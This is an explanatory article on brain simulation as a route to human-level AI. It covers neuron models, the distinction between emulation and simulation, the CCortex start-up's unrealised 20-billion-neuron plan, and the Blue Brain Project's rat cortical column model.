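# Brain simulation projects and the path to human-level AI: Blue Brain, CCortex and their successors

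## What simulating a brain means, and how it could lead to AGI

Brain simulation means using computers to reproduce the activity of nervous tissue. The models range from a few cells to a patch of cortex (the folded outer layer of the human brain) to entire brains. Neuroscientists build them mainly to understand how brains work and how they fail. Since 2003, several companies, governments and universities have set out to simulate whole mammalian brains. The start-up project CCortex and the Swiss Blue Brain Project were the first of these efforts, some of which promised a working simulation of a human brain within a decade.

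A working software simulation of a human brain would presumably be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called human-level AI. An AGI can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. How close a model comes to that depends on which parts of the brain its builders copied, and in how much detail.

### Neurons, synapses and wiring

Neurons are the cells that carry signals in a nervous system. A human brain has about 86 billion of them, a mouse brain 70 million and an adult fruit fly brain 140,000, while the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* has about 300 in its whole body, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of a technical survey (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

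A typical neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends signals along a fibre called the axon. When incoming signals push the voltage across the cell's membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike (or action potential), a pulse of about a millisecond that runs down the axon. All the spikes of one neuron look much alike, so the information lies in whether and when they occur. Most neurons of *C. elegans* seem to pass on smoothly graded voltages instead of spikes.

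A synapse is the junction at which one neuron acts on another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical, the neurotransmitter, which slightly raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. The size of this change is the synapse's strength. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, puts the number of synapses per mammalian neuron at between 8,000 and 30,000, often with several going to the same partner neuron.

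Synapses and the wiring between neurons change with use. This is called plasticity, and it is how a brain learns and remembers. Some changes fade within seconds, while others last for hours or days. Modellers usually represent the longer-lasting changes with a rule that strengthens a synapse when its two neurons are active together. In one popular version, the synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. This simple version omits the effects of bursts and firing rate on real synapses. The rules for how a neuron and its synapses change over hours, days and years are called its update rules. A model can correctly reproduce how a cell responds within a second without having any update rules.

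A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses. Researchers make one by slicing dead brain tissue, photographing the slices under an electron microscope and tracing the neurons through the images. The images show the wiring very well but little of the chemistry, such as which neurotransmitter a synapse uses or which ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) sit in the membrane. That chemistry helps determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a cell fires, so modellers also want recordings from living neurons.

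### From point neurons to molecules

Anyone who models a neuron has to decide how much of it to leave out. A point neuron has no shape. It adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The simplest common version is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, from which Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, in *Neuronal Dynamics*, a standard textbook, build up the more elaborate ones. Their section *Integrate-And-Fire Models* treats the membrane as an electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it:

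τ · du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R · I

Here u is the voltage and u₀ its resting value. I is the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, and τ a time constant, about 10 milliseconds in a typical neuron. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back to rest. The second is the push from the input. When u reaches the threshold, the program notes a spike and resets the voltage. For a constant current switched on at rest, the solution up to the first spike is

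u(t) = u₀ + R · I · (1 − e^(−t/τ))

A simulated neuron might have a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, a firing threshold of −50, a resistance of 10 megaohms and a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Without a threshold, a current of 3 nanoamperes would raise its voltage by 30 millivolts, towards −40. The neuron fires after a rise of only 20 millivolts, which takes 10 × ln 3, or about 11 milliseconds. The voltage then resets and climbs again, so the neuron fires about 91 times a second. At 4 nanoamperes it fires about 144 times a second, and at 1.9 it never fires, because the voltage levels off at −51. If the 3-nanoampere current stops after 5 milliseconds, the voltage has risen by 11.8 millivolts, and 10 milliseconds later only 4.3 of those remain. Weak inputs therefore add up only when they arrive close together.

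In a network, the current into each neuron is the sum of the inputs from its synapses. This type of brain model consists of a list of neurons, a table of connection strengths, and the equation above, which the computer solves repeatedly. This takes little computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each millisecond of simulated time. A slightly richer point neuron, the Izhikevich model, has a second variable and can also fire in bursts.

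In both models the modeller adds the spike by hand, but in the Hodgkin–Huxley model the equations produce the spike, including its threshold and shape. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described three currents across the membrane of the squid's giant axon. The textbook section *Hodgkin-Huxley Model* lists them as sodium, potassium and a leak made up mainly of chloride. The sodium and potassium channels open and close with the voltage. A small rise in voltage opens some sodium channels and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels, producing the upstroke of the spike. Then the sodium channels shut, potassium flows out and the voltage drops. A researcher can alter one type of channel, as a drug or a mutation would, and see how the firing changes. The model needs at least four variables per neuron and from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations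 per millisecond.

A multi-compartment model represents a neuron's shape by dividing the cell into electrically distinct segments, each with its own channels, and letting the voltage in one affect its neighbours. Such a model can reproduce a local spike in a single dendrite, or a cell that responds only when two inputs arrive together on the same branch. Some models have thousands of compartments, though two to five may be enough for many purposes. Molecular dynamics is more detailed still and simulates individual atoms. Even on very fast machines, these simulations cover at most a few microseconds, while a channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect molecular dynamics to supply numbers for coarser models and do not expect anyone to simulate a brain with it.

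*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop, sorts brain models into eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions. Coarse models need less computing power than fine ones, which require enormous computers, but the modeller has to understand what whole brain regions do rather than little more than basic physics and chemistry. In an informal poll, most workshop participants put the level needed to copy a brain between spiking point neurons and compartment models that also track the chemicals in each segment of a neuron. Two thought that coarser models might be enough, and two suspected that proteins and their arrangement inside the cell would matter, at least at first.

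More detail does not by itself make a model more accurate. Every added channel or compartment brings parameters that researchers must measure or guess, and very different sets of values can produce nearly the same output. A detailed model that relies on many guesses may match real tissue less closely than a simple one based on good data.

### Simulation and emulation

In everyday use, "brain simulation" means any of these models. Sandberg and Bostrom also use "simulation" more narrowly, for a model that mimics the outward results of a system. Borrowing a term from computer science, they call a model an "emulation" if it mimics the system's internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

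Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain's state x as changing by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(input, x(t)), and its output as g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its own rule of change is also f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences at the start grow until two runs have nothing in common. No model could therefore track a real brain for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring instead that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the original brain might have done whatever the model does.

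Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so good imitation on topics the diary covers is weak evidence about the model's internal workings.

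People in the field do not use "simulation" and "emulation" consistently. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) calls language models very successful brain simulations, but *Building Brains on a Computer*, also by Schons, says they are not brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's. Both definitions of emulation refer to a chosen level of detail, so a model can be an emulation at the level of point neurons but not at the level of proteins.

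To make the term harder to stretch, Zanichelli and colleagues set a floor. A minimal brain emulation must

- cover approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons;
- run at the timescale of neuronal spiking.

A model that meets these conditions is only a candidate. Researchers still have to test how faithful it is by comparing its predictions with a real brain. The web edition defines "whole" as 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, while the full report counts a recording as whole-brain if it covers more than 90% of neurons. By the looser figure, a whole-brain emulation is a model of at least about 90% of a brain's neurons that behaves like the original because it carries out the same internal causal steps at a chosen level of detail. An upload is an emulation of one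 particular animal or person, made from a scan of its brain.

The minimum standard does not require hormones, a body or plasticity, so a model could meet it without ever learning anything. Schons's own standard, for what he calls biologically faithful emulation, is much higher. It includes the growth and pruning of connections, multi-compartment neurons, non-neural cells, interacting chemical signals that adjust whole circuits, and embodiment, which means connecting the model to a simulated or robotic body so that its outputs move the body and the results return as input.

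The missing plasticity is a serious problem for AGI, since most intellectual work involves learning. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success, a "functional" emulation produces basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of sleep. Learning becomes a requirement at the "species generic" level, where an emulation has the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity. An "individual" emulation also keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills, and corresponds to an upload. An emulation higher on the scale can fill a social role, for instance by doing every task in a normal human job. AGI roughly means doing this across many jobs, and the emulation does not have to reproduce a particular person.

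### Three ways from a brain model to AGI

**Copying a brain without understanding it.** Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how they affect each other, but not a theory of why the arrangement is intelligent. If thinking depends on neurons oscillating in step, for example, a correct model of the neurons will reproduce this even if its builders don't know it matters. They add that some understanding is indispensable in practice, to decide which data to collect and to test the result. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* splits the job into two parts, both necessary. Scanning captures the state of one brain, and "functionalization" means finding out how neurons compute and how that changes over time.

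**Extracting the brain's algorithms.** In this approach, researchers use the model to learn how the brain solves problems. Schons argues that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to solve problems of perception and control, and that an accurate model would let engineers find the solutions and use them elsewhere, much as researchers search plants and animals for drugs. This requires the understanding that copying tries to do without, but it may need much less detail. A commenter on the forum post *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* holds that the useful function of a neuron is always simpler than the neuron, and cites work in which dendrites carry out little more than logical ANDs and ORs. A partial model could also be enough. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that partial emulations must come before a whole one, and that AI developers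 could use them to build dangerous systems before any emulated person exists.

**Borrowing loose design ideas.** Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of simplified neurons could perform logical operations. In 1951 Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a machine from vacuum tubes and motorised dials that adjusted its own connections in response to reward. Artificial neural networks, including today's language models, descend from this work. They keep the idea of many simple units with adjustable connections and drop nearly everything else about the brain. Schons likens the result to an aeroplane, which flies without feathers or flapping wings. Most of this work is purpose-built AI, designed and trained to do tasks whether or not it resembles a brain. It needs no brain scan, and a large brain simulation contributes to it only if someone notices a useful principle along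 the way.

### What copying assumes

Extracting and borrowing are judged by whether the resulting AI works. The case for copying rests on the prediction that a good enough replica will be intelligent even if nobody can explain why, and that prediction depends on other assumptions.

One premise is that a computer can calculate the brain's causal workings. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the brain as a vast network whose state consists of variables such as ion concentrations and receptor densities, and find it plausible that someone will build a mechanistic simulation of the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can compute anything that a physical process can. They allow for exceptions in the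 brain as long as these don't affect behaviour. The premise is a claim about physics, and a persistent mismatch between careful emulations and real brains would be evidence against it. Whether the calculation is feasible in practice is a further empirical question.

Another premise is that researchers can measure the relevant detail. This is an empirical matter, and it assumes that detail below some level can be ignored, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following each atom, because the large-scale behaviour does not depend on the small-scale particulars. They have no such shortcut for a turbulent fluid, where small-scale differences affect the large-scale flow. If the brain has scale separation at the level of, say, synapses, a scan at that level could suffice. If it has none at any level, whole-brain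 emulation is infeasible. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating single neurons, which gives some reason for caution. How much of the body a model must include is also an empirical question.

The last premise is that a faithful copy would think. If thinking means solving problems, learning and holding a conversation, this premise adds little to the other two, because a model that reproduces the causes of a person's behaviour should reproduce the behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom accordingly see no strong metaphysical assumption in any of their levels up to the emulation that can do a human job. If thinking means having conscious experience, the premise is philosophical and requires that the same mental state can occur in silicon as well as in cells.

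Critics object that a simulated brain would not think, just as simulated water is not wet. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) answers by distinguishing duplication, which reproduces the biology itself, from realization, in which a system's own physical dynamics are organized like the brain's in the respects that matter for consciousness. On this view, consciousness depends on realization, so a system need not duplicate the biology, but it must do more than match the brain's outputs.

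AGI, in the sense of a system that can do intellectual work, requires only the first meaning. A system that did a capable person's job with no inner life would still qualify. The second meaning matters to whether an emulation could suffer and whether a person who paid for an upload would have any reason to look forward to it.

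## CCortex: a start-up's plan for a 20-billion-neuron cortex

On 14 September 2003, Marcos Guillen, who had made his money from a Spanish internet provider, told a conference at Stanford University that his new company, Artificial Development, would build a software emulation of the human cortex. The company, based in Mountain View, California, called the system CCortex and planned to run 20 billion spiking neurons on a cluster of 1,000 ordinary PC processors. Two days later, it said in a press release, carried by Space Daily as *Artificial Development To Build Biggest Spiking Neural Network* (2003), that it had assembled the first working part of the cluster and would start testing in October. It expected the finished machine to rank among the 20 fastest computers in the world.

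Chou's *Human Neural Network Simulation* gives the fullest account of the plan, reproducing all 28 of Guillen's slides and the questions that followed. Guillen argued that current theories of the mind dealt with very large populations of neurons interacting in three dimensions, and that nobody could test them on small networks. His proposed "engineering approach" was to build the model first and then use it to test theories of memory and consciousness.

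### The design

By Guillen's count, some 70 billion of the brain's 85 billion neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and only 12 to 15 billion are in the cerebrum, which includes the cortex. Guillen described the cerebellum as a motor brain for fine movements. He acknowledged new evidence that it does more than that, but argued that young individuals who lose it often show few obvious difficulties, so the rest of the brain can apparently learn to manage without it. Leaving out most of the cerebellum removed about four-fifths of the neurons. Even if CCortex worked perfectly, it would cover less than a quarter of the brain's neurons and so would not be a whole-brain emulation.

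Four databases would describe the network:

- The neuron database had an entry for every neuron, with its type, position, number of connections and whether it was firing.
- The synaptic weight database had an 8-bit value for every pair of connected neurons. That one byte, which can take 256 values, was to encode the strength of the connection and where it sat relative to the cell body.
- The circuitry database held the links between different networks, and controlled input, output and the traffic between brain structures.
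- The neuron-type database held the properties that neurons of one type share, such as how they adapt and the rate and shape of their spikes.

A program called the Spiking Neuron Engine would run the simulation. Thousands of copies would run at once, several on each of the cluster's 500 two-processor nodes, and each copy would process its own portion of the data. When a neuron was due for an update, the engine would look up the properties of its type, calculate whether it had reached its firing threshold and, if so, fire it. The engine would then record the neuron's new state and adjust its synaptic weights where needed. It would skip any neuron that had no input and no recent stimulation. A researcher could test a new theory of how neurons behave by changing the algorithm and running the network again.

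The slides describe what each database would contain but give much less detail about where the data would come from. Guillen spoke of a "live database" that would take in past and new discoveries about the brain's structure. In 2003 those discoveries included typical cell types and densities, but no one had mapped every synapse in a human cortex or measured the synapses' strengths. CCortex would therefore have had to guess its 20 trillion initial weights and then learn better ones.

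### Guillen's arithmetic

Guillen estimated the computing load by multiplying three numbers:

20 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 50 updates a second = 10^15 operations a second

Each of these is a simple operation on an 8-bit number. Four such numbers fit into a 32-bit word, so he equated the total with 250 teraflops (trillion FLOP/s) of 32-bit arithmetic, roughly the power of 62,500 Pentium 4 chips, Intel's desktop processor of the time, at 4 gigaflops each. He planned to use 1,000 processors, with a combined peak of 4 teraflops according to his slides and 4.8 according to the press release. The cluster was between 52 and 63 times too slow to run the network in real time. The simulation could still run at a slower pace, taking about a minute to work through each second of brain activity.

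Memory was a harder problem. At one byte each, 20 trillion weights fill 20 terabytes. That is 13 to 20 times as much as the cluster's working memory, which the company gave as 1.5 terabytes in the press release and 1 terabyte in later descriptions. The planned 80 terabytes of disk could hold the weights, but processors fetch data far more slowly from disk than from working memory.

The company was also inconsistent about the number of connections. Guillen's slides gave 20 trillion and the press release 2 trillion. Its later descriptions went back to 20 trillion, so the smaller number may have been a slip. It would have made the project look much more feasible:

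| | 20 trillion connections (talk) | 2 trillion connections (press release) | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections per neuron | 1,000 | 100 | – |
| Computing speed, by Guillen's method | 250 teraflops | 25 teraflops | 4 to 4.8 teraflops |
| Memory for weights | 20 terabytes | 2 terabytes | 1 to 1.5 terabytes |

A real mammalian neuron has at least eight times as many synapses as even the larger of the two versions allows per neuron.

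Guillen called 250 teraflops a theoretical maximum and expected to need far less, because the engine would update only the neurons with something to respond to. To fit the cluster, this shortcut had to eliminate about 98% of the work, which was possible only if neurons fired rarely. That conflicts with the assumption on his slides that most neurons fire 40 to 60 times a second. At that rate, nearly every neuron is active at nearly every one of the 50 updates, so the engine can skip almost nothing. If neurons fired only once a second on average, the load would fall to about 5 teraflops, close to the cluster's theoretical peak.

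A silent synapse still has a strength that the program must store, so quiet neurons do not save memory. Guillen relied on data compression instead. He argued that most structures in the brain are redundant, that long runs of weights would compress easily, and that simple algorithms could work on the compressed data. Fitting 20 trillion weights into 1 to 1.5 terabytes leaves about half a bit for each. That may be possible in a new network whose weights follow a few statistical rules. A network that has learned a great deal is harder to compress, because what it has learned lies in the differences between its weights. The program also has to store which neurons each connection joins. Picking out one neuron among 20 billion takes 35 bits, so a plain list of targets for 20 trillion connections would fill about 88 terabytes, more than the weights and more than the disks in the press release. Shorter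 addresses for nearby neurons would reduce this, but Guillen's estimate did not include any storage for the list of targets.

To show that such totals exaggerate, Guillen applied the same method to the Pentium 4. Its 100 million transistors switched at up to 4 billion cycles a second, which makes 4 × 10^17 one-bit operations a second, or 12,500 teraflops of 32-bit arithmetic. By this reckoning, emulating one Pentium 4 would take about 3 million of them. Counting every component can indeed hugely overstate the computing needed. Programmers can ignore the transistors and emulate a Pentium with far less computing because Intel documents what its instructions do. But nobody had a similar manual for the cortex, so it was hard to know which parts of the calculation could safely be left out.

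Some of the audience thought Guillen's maximum was far too low. KurzweilAI's *Supercomputer-based neural net to mimic the brain planned* (2003) reports an objection from Ramez Naam, then head of a nanotechnology company, that neurons do much more than add up inputs. He said they have their own memory and change which genes they express and which proteins they make in response to past activity. He put the lowest credible estimate at 10^21 or 10^22 operations a second, at least a million times Guillen's figure. A questioner at the talk also cited 10^21, and Guillen replied: "We're just starting. We're not there yet." Naam's number assumes that a useful model must include much cellular detail. Even the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs only about 2 × 10^16 operations a second for 20 billion neurons, before counting synapses. But Guillen's figure was low even for simple neurons. Fifty updates a second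 means one every 20 milliseconds, too coarse to follow single spikes or, often, the order in which two neurons fire. Updating the whole network in such steps would lose much of the timing that the company advertised as its advance over older neural networks.

### A business without neuroscientists

Guillen called the cluster a test bed and did not plan to sell it. He wanted to use it to understand human intelligence better and to develop "new, patentable algorithms" from what he learned. The first goal was to work out the "neural memory algorithm", which he expected to lead to much better language interfaces for computers, phones and cars, along with better search engines, databases and pattern recognition. He then aimed to reproduce the decision-making abilities of a mammal, which he said would reshape the computer industry, and finally human-level cognition.

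The eventual product would probably be an appliance, a board of reprogrammable chips or a custom chip. Guillen pointed to graphics processors, which by his figures delivered 300 gigaflops for $300. At that price, the 250 teraflops in his estimate would have cost about $250,000, provided that graphics chips could do the work and had enough memory. This was a reasonable guess about hardware, but the algorithms still had to be found.

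Guillen was paying for the project himself. When asked whether it was academic or commercial, he answered that the staff were all computer programmers, with no neurologists. He said that plenty of brain research had been published but no one had put it together. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked how the system would model language. Guillen answered, "That problem is way ahead of us", and said that for now they were trying to get as close to the human brain as possible. Language was central to the products he had just described, so the business depended on a capability he had no design for. Goertzel told KurzweilAI that the company seemed to have no particular insight into how the brain produces intelligent behaviour. He expected nothing very interesting from its first efforts, but thought it might do better later with help from people who knew the neuroscience.

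### Kjell, the critics and the sale of Ad.com

By July 2004, the company's publicity described CCortex as if it already existed. *An artificial cortex has 20 billion neurons* (The World 2 Come, 2004) describes it as up to 10,000 times larger than any earlier attempt to replicate features of human intelligence, and as the first neural system with a complexity "rivaling that of the mammalian brain". On its own website, the company wrote more cautiously that CCortex would represent up to 20 billion neurons "upon completion", according to a copy posted to a forum as *The CCortex Project*. Neuron count was a poor measure of progress in any case, because a network can have as many neurons as a cortex without doing anything a cortex does. Later simulations did reach 20 billion neurons, on far larger computers.

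The company also announced a working program called Kjell, its first "Autonomous Cognitive Model". A trainer typed simple commands into a text console, and Kjell's answers appeared there as text. Populations of simulated neurons competed to produce a response, and the trainer rewarded or discouraged the winner, which changed the strength of the pathways behind it. The company admitted that Kjell had no visual or auditory cortex and that its hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, could not yet perform most of its normal functions. The company still suggested immediate uses in data mining, network security, search and language processing.

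Learning from reward is real learning, but it takes far fewer than 20 billion neurons, as Minsky and Edmonds's machine had shown half a century earlier. In the student essay *CCortex*, Krefting (2005) objected that Kjell learned in only one of the many ways people do. The company gave no test scores or transcripts to show how much Kjell had learned, and it did not say how large a network Kjell ran on.

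An anonymous blogger who wrote spiking-network simulations made a more technical case in *Artificial Development* (2005). The blogger argued that nobody knew the algorithm that wires a human brain as it grows, or how to teach spiking networks anything beyond simple auto-association, in which a network recalls a stored pattern from part of it. Researchers could not yet get a network to combine "red" and "apple" into "red apple". If that was right, a faster cluster would not have helped, because the company would not have known what to run on it.

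The blogger also doubted the scale. Spreading 20 billion neurons over 500 nodes puts 40 million neurons and 40 billion connections on each computer. The blogger could comfortably fit only 200,000 neurons with 100 synapses each, or 20 million synapses, into just under a gigabyte of memory, and even in light activity that network ran 200 times slower than real time. CCortex needed to fit 2,000 times as many connections into each computer's two or three gigabytes. The blogger used a fairly demanding neuron model, and better code might have narrowed the gap, but by nowhere near a factor of 2,000.

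No published paper, benchmark result or outside test of CCortex is known, and there is no good evidence that the 20-billion-neuron network ever ran. The company's descriptions were still circulating on blogs in 2008, but by then it had given up its web address, Ad.com. According to The Next Web's *Domain name Ad.com acquired for $1.4 Million* (2009), the name passed from Artificial Development to Guillen in January 2008. In a comment on TheDomains' *AOL claim to Ad.com is based more on a pending trademark* (2009), however, Guillen wrote that he had owned it since 1997. It is unclear when the company closed.

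In April 2009 the internet advertising entrepreneur Divyank Turakhia won Ad.com at auction for $1.4 million, but he refused to complete the purchase because AOL, which owned Advertising.com, claimed rights to the name. Guillen sued for breach of contract in Los Angeles, as Domain Name Wire reported in *Ad.com sale falls through, lawsuit filed* (2009). The sale was still unresolved in February 2010, when Jackson wrote in *Over-Reaching AOL Loses a Battle in Their Trademark War Against Advertise.com* (2010) that Guillen would be free to sell if AOL suffered a final defeat in a related case.

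## Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

On 1 July 2005, IBM and the Swiss university EPFL (École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne) launched the Blue Brain Project, which aimed to simulate mammalian brains in close biological detail. Its director, Henry Markram, had a laboratory of neuroscientists who had spent ten years recording from thousands of neurons in slices of rat cortex. CCortex had no such laboratory. Markram began with 10,000 neurons, far fewer than the 20 billion simple ones Guillen had planned, but wanted each to behave like a real cell.

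### Markram's plan

Markram set out his aims in an article in February 2006. In a detailed model, researchers could alter one type of ion channel, neuron or synapse at a time and see what changed, which is rarely possible in living tissue. They could study how a circuit stores and retrieves memories, and look for weak points where a small defect does great damage. Such weak points might explain neurological and psychiatric diseases and suggest treatments. Markram also hoped to trace how intelligence emerges from neurons, and he expected the models to reveal circuit designs that industry could build into chips for intelligent devices.

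He thought this intelligence would differ in kind from that of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by considering 200 million moves a second. In his view, Deep Blue ran through if–then rules, and learning algorithms perhaps only acquired more of them. He thought brains could go further because each level of biology has properties that the level below lacks. Molecules do things that atoms cannot, and networks of neurons may do things that single neurons cannot. This analogy is a good reason to model how neurons interact, but a weaker reason to model every branch and ion channel, since even a network of very simple units has properties that its units lack.

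Markram also defended the detail by arguing that modellers can engineer the same function in many ways, so a network of point neurons that performs it may reveal little about how the brain does. He later attacked IBM's cat-sized cortex model on similar grounds.

IBM provided a prototype of its Blue Gene/L computer. Its four racks held 8,192 processors with a combined peak of 22.4 teraflops, about five times the peak planned for CCortex. Markram estimated that the machine could simulate up to 100 million simple neurons or 100,000 very detailed ones, so using detailed neurons reduced the maximum size of his simulation by a factor of 1,000.

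### Building a column of cortex

The first goal was to model a column, a cylinder of cortex about half a millimetre wide and 1.5 millimetres high that runs through all six layers. Circuits in different parts of the cortex resemble each other, and Markram hoped to adapt one template to other regions, ages and species. He chose the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, of two-week-old rats. Neurons are easy to see in tissue of that age, and many laboratories had already studied it. Mice would have offered better genetic tools, but their neurons are so small that recording from the dendrites is difficult.

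The project had a first version of the column running by early 2006. In October 2015, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described the refined version, a model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in 0.29 cubic millimetres.

The team recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain tissue. Of these, 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify, and the team traced 1,009 in three dimensions. Slicing cuts off branches, so a program added the missing ends to the traced neurons. Another program made copies of each neuron with slightly different branch angles and lengths, so that the model would not contain thousands of identical cells. The resulting library covered 55 types of neuron, classified by shape.

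The team injected standard currents into more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the electrical responses into 11 types. Some cells fire steadily, while others stutter or start with a burst. Combining shape and electrical type gave 207 kinds of neuron. For each kind, a program spread Hodgkin–Huxley models of up to 13 ion channels over the cell and searched for the channel densities that best reproduced features such as the height, width and frequency of the recorded spikes. The team then tested the fitted cells with currents not used in the fitting, and kept about 40% of them. Markram had estimated in 2006 that fitting 10,000 neurons this way would take about 10,000 days on ordinary computers, and he wanted Blue Gene to do it in one day.

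A program placed cells in the volume layer by layer, in the proportions found in real tissue. Published counts ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the number of synapses in the model. The team counted again in new tissue and found about 109,000.

Another program searched for every place where an axon came close enough to a dendrite to touch it, and turned some of these touches into synapses. In 2006 Markram reported that this search took far more computing than the simulation itself.

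In Blue Brain's original design, each processor simulated one neuron, using a version of the program NEURON. When a neuron fired, its processor sent messages to the processors of its target neurons, with a delay that depended on the length of the axon. Blue Gene as a whole thus mimicked the layout of the circuit. Zusi, in *Digital Rat Brain*, puts the load of the 2015 model at a billion calculations for every 25 microseconds. This works out to about 1.3 million calculations per neuron per millisecond, at least 30,000 times as many as a simple point neuron needs.

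### Wiring by inference

Blue Brain inferred most of the connections from the shapes and positions of the cells. To measure a synaptic connection directly, an experimenter has to put electrodes into both neurons at once, and 31,000 neurons have nearly a billion possible connections, counting each direction separately. Even the 55 types of shape can be paired in 3,025 ways, and researchers had measured only a small fraction of these. In 2015 nobody had traced all the wiring in a piece of cortex this large under an electron microscope.

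Predicting synapses from the neurons' shapes alone gives far too many. In the digital tissue, axons came close to dendrites at some 640 million places, or touches. The program first deleted touches at random, then removed connections with too few touches, because real pairs of connected neurons usually share several synapses. Finally, it deleted whole connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons and the share of connected pairs matched measurements. About one touch in 17 remained as a synapse, and these synapses formed about 8 million connections, which join less than 1% of the possible pairs of neurons.

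The program selects which connections survive at random, so each run produces a different circuit. Markram and colleagues built 42 versions, some based on measurements of layer thickness and cell density in individual animals and others on the averages. The versions had similar overall statistics, but none copied a particular rat's cortex or included what a rat had learned through changes in particular synapses. The column therefore lacks the accurate connectome that even a minimal emulation needs by the standards of Zanichelli and colleagues.

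The team also had to guess at the strengths of the synapses. It had no measurements for most types of connection, so it used averages for broad classes. Where it did have measurements, the simulated responses were too weak. The team concluded that earlier experiments had underestimated the currents, by a factor of about three at excitatory synapses and two at inhibitory ones, and raised the values until the responses matched. This correction was reasonable, because other recent studies had found errors of similar size, but the team still chose the new values to fit the data.

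The model's lack of connections to the rest of the brain was a bigger problem for anyone interested in cognition. Markram and colleagues calculated that a real column of this size contains about 184 million synapses and that only 20% of them come from neurons inside it. A separate electron microscope count gave a similar total, 182 million. The other 80% carry signals from the rest of the brain, which the model did not include. The team replaced these signals with a steady current into each cell and, in some experiments, artificial input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex.

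### What the column did

The team first simulated a slice of cortex in a dish, using seven columns side by side with 139,834 neurons in all. It set the calcium in the surrounding fluid to 2 millimolar, the usual laboratory level. Calcium affects how readily synapses release neurotransmitter. Bursts of activity swept through the model about once a second, much as they do in real slices. When the team lowered the calcium to 1 millimolar, close to the level in a living brain, the bursts stopped and the neurons fired irregularly and out of step, probably because low calcium weakens excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones. The team then lowered the calcium in real slices and saw the same change. This is some of the best evidence for the model, because the simulation predicted the result before the experiment.

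Markram and colleagues also compared the column with experiments on living animals. They did not adjust the model to fit each one, a policy they called "zero tweak", and it reproduced several findings:

- After a simulated touch to a whisker, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally led. Fewer cells reduced their firing than in real rats.
- Groups of three neurons repeated precisely timed sequences of spikes.
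- Some neurons fired along with the rest of the network ("choristers") and others went their own way ("soloists"). The model had somewhat too many choristers.
- Excitatory inputs to different neurons rose and fell together, but inhibition largely cancelled them, so the neurons' spikes were nearly uncorrelated.

These matches are more convincing than a single curve fitted to a single experiment, but they depended on the choice of calcium level. The team ran the tests near the level at which the network switches between its two states, and the spike sequences disappeared when they lowered calcium well below that level. The model also failed to reproduce the alternation between active and silent periods seen in living cortex. The team suspected that this alternation requires other brain regions or chemical signals that the model lacked.

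In the experiment closest to perception, the team stimulated two nearby spots in turn to test whether single neurons responded differently to two touches. Many did when the spots were 150 micrometres apart, and a few did at 50. An observer could therefore have worked out from the spikes which spot the team had stimulated, but nothing in the model used that information to make a decision.

The column could not learn either. Markram's 2006 design had included rules for plasticity, but synapses in the 2015 model changed strength only briefly, during a rapid series of spikes. The model also left out glia (the brain's non-neural support cells), blood vessels and the chemical signals that adjust whole circuits.

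### Larger models, from few measured cells

Blue Brain then applied the method to much larger pieces of rat brain. *Modeling and Simulation of Neocortical Micro- and Mesocircuitry. Part I* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2024) describes the anatomy of a model that covers most of the somatosensory cortex. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's electrical activity. Five laboratories together built another model, which covers CA1, a region of the hippocampus, in one hemisphere. *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus* (Romani, Antonietti and colleagues, 2024) describes that model.

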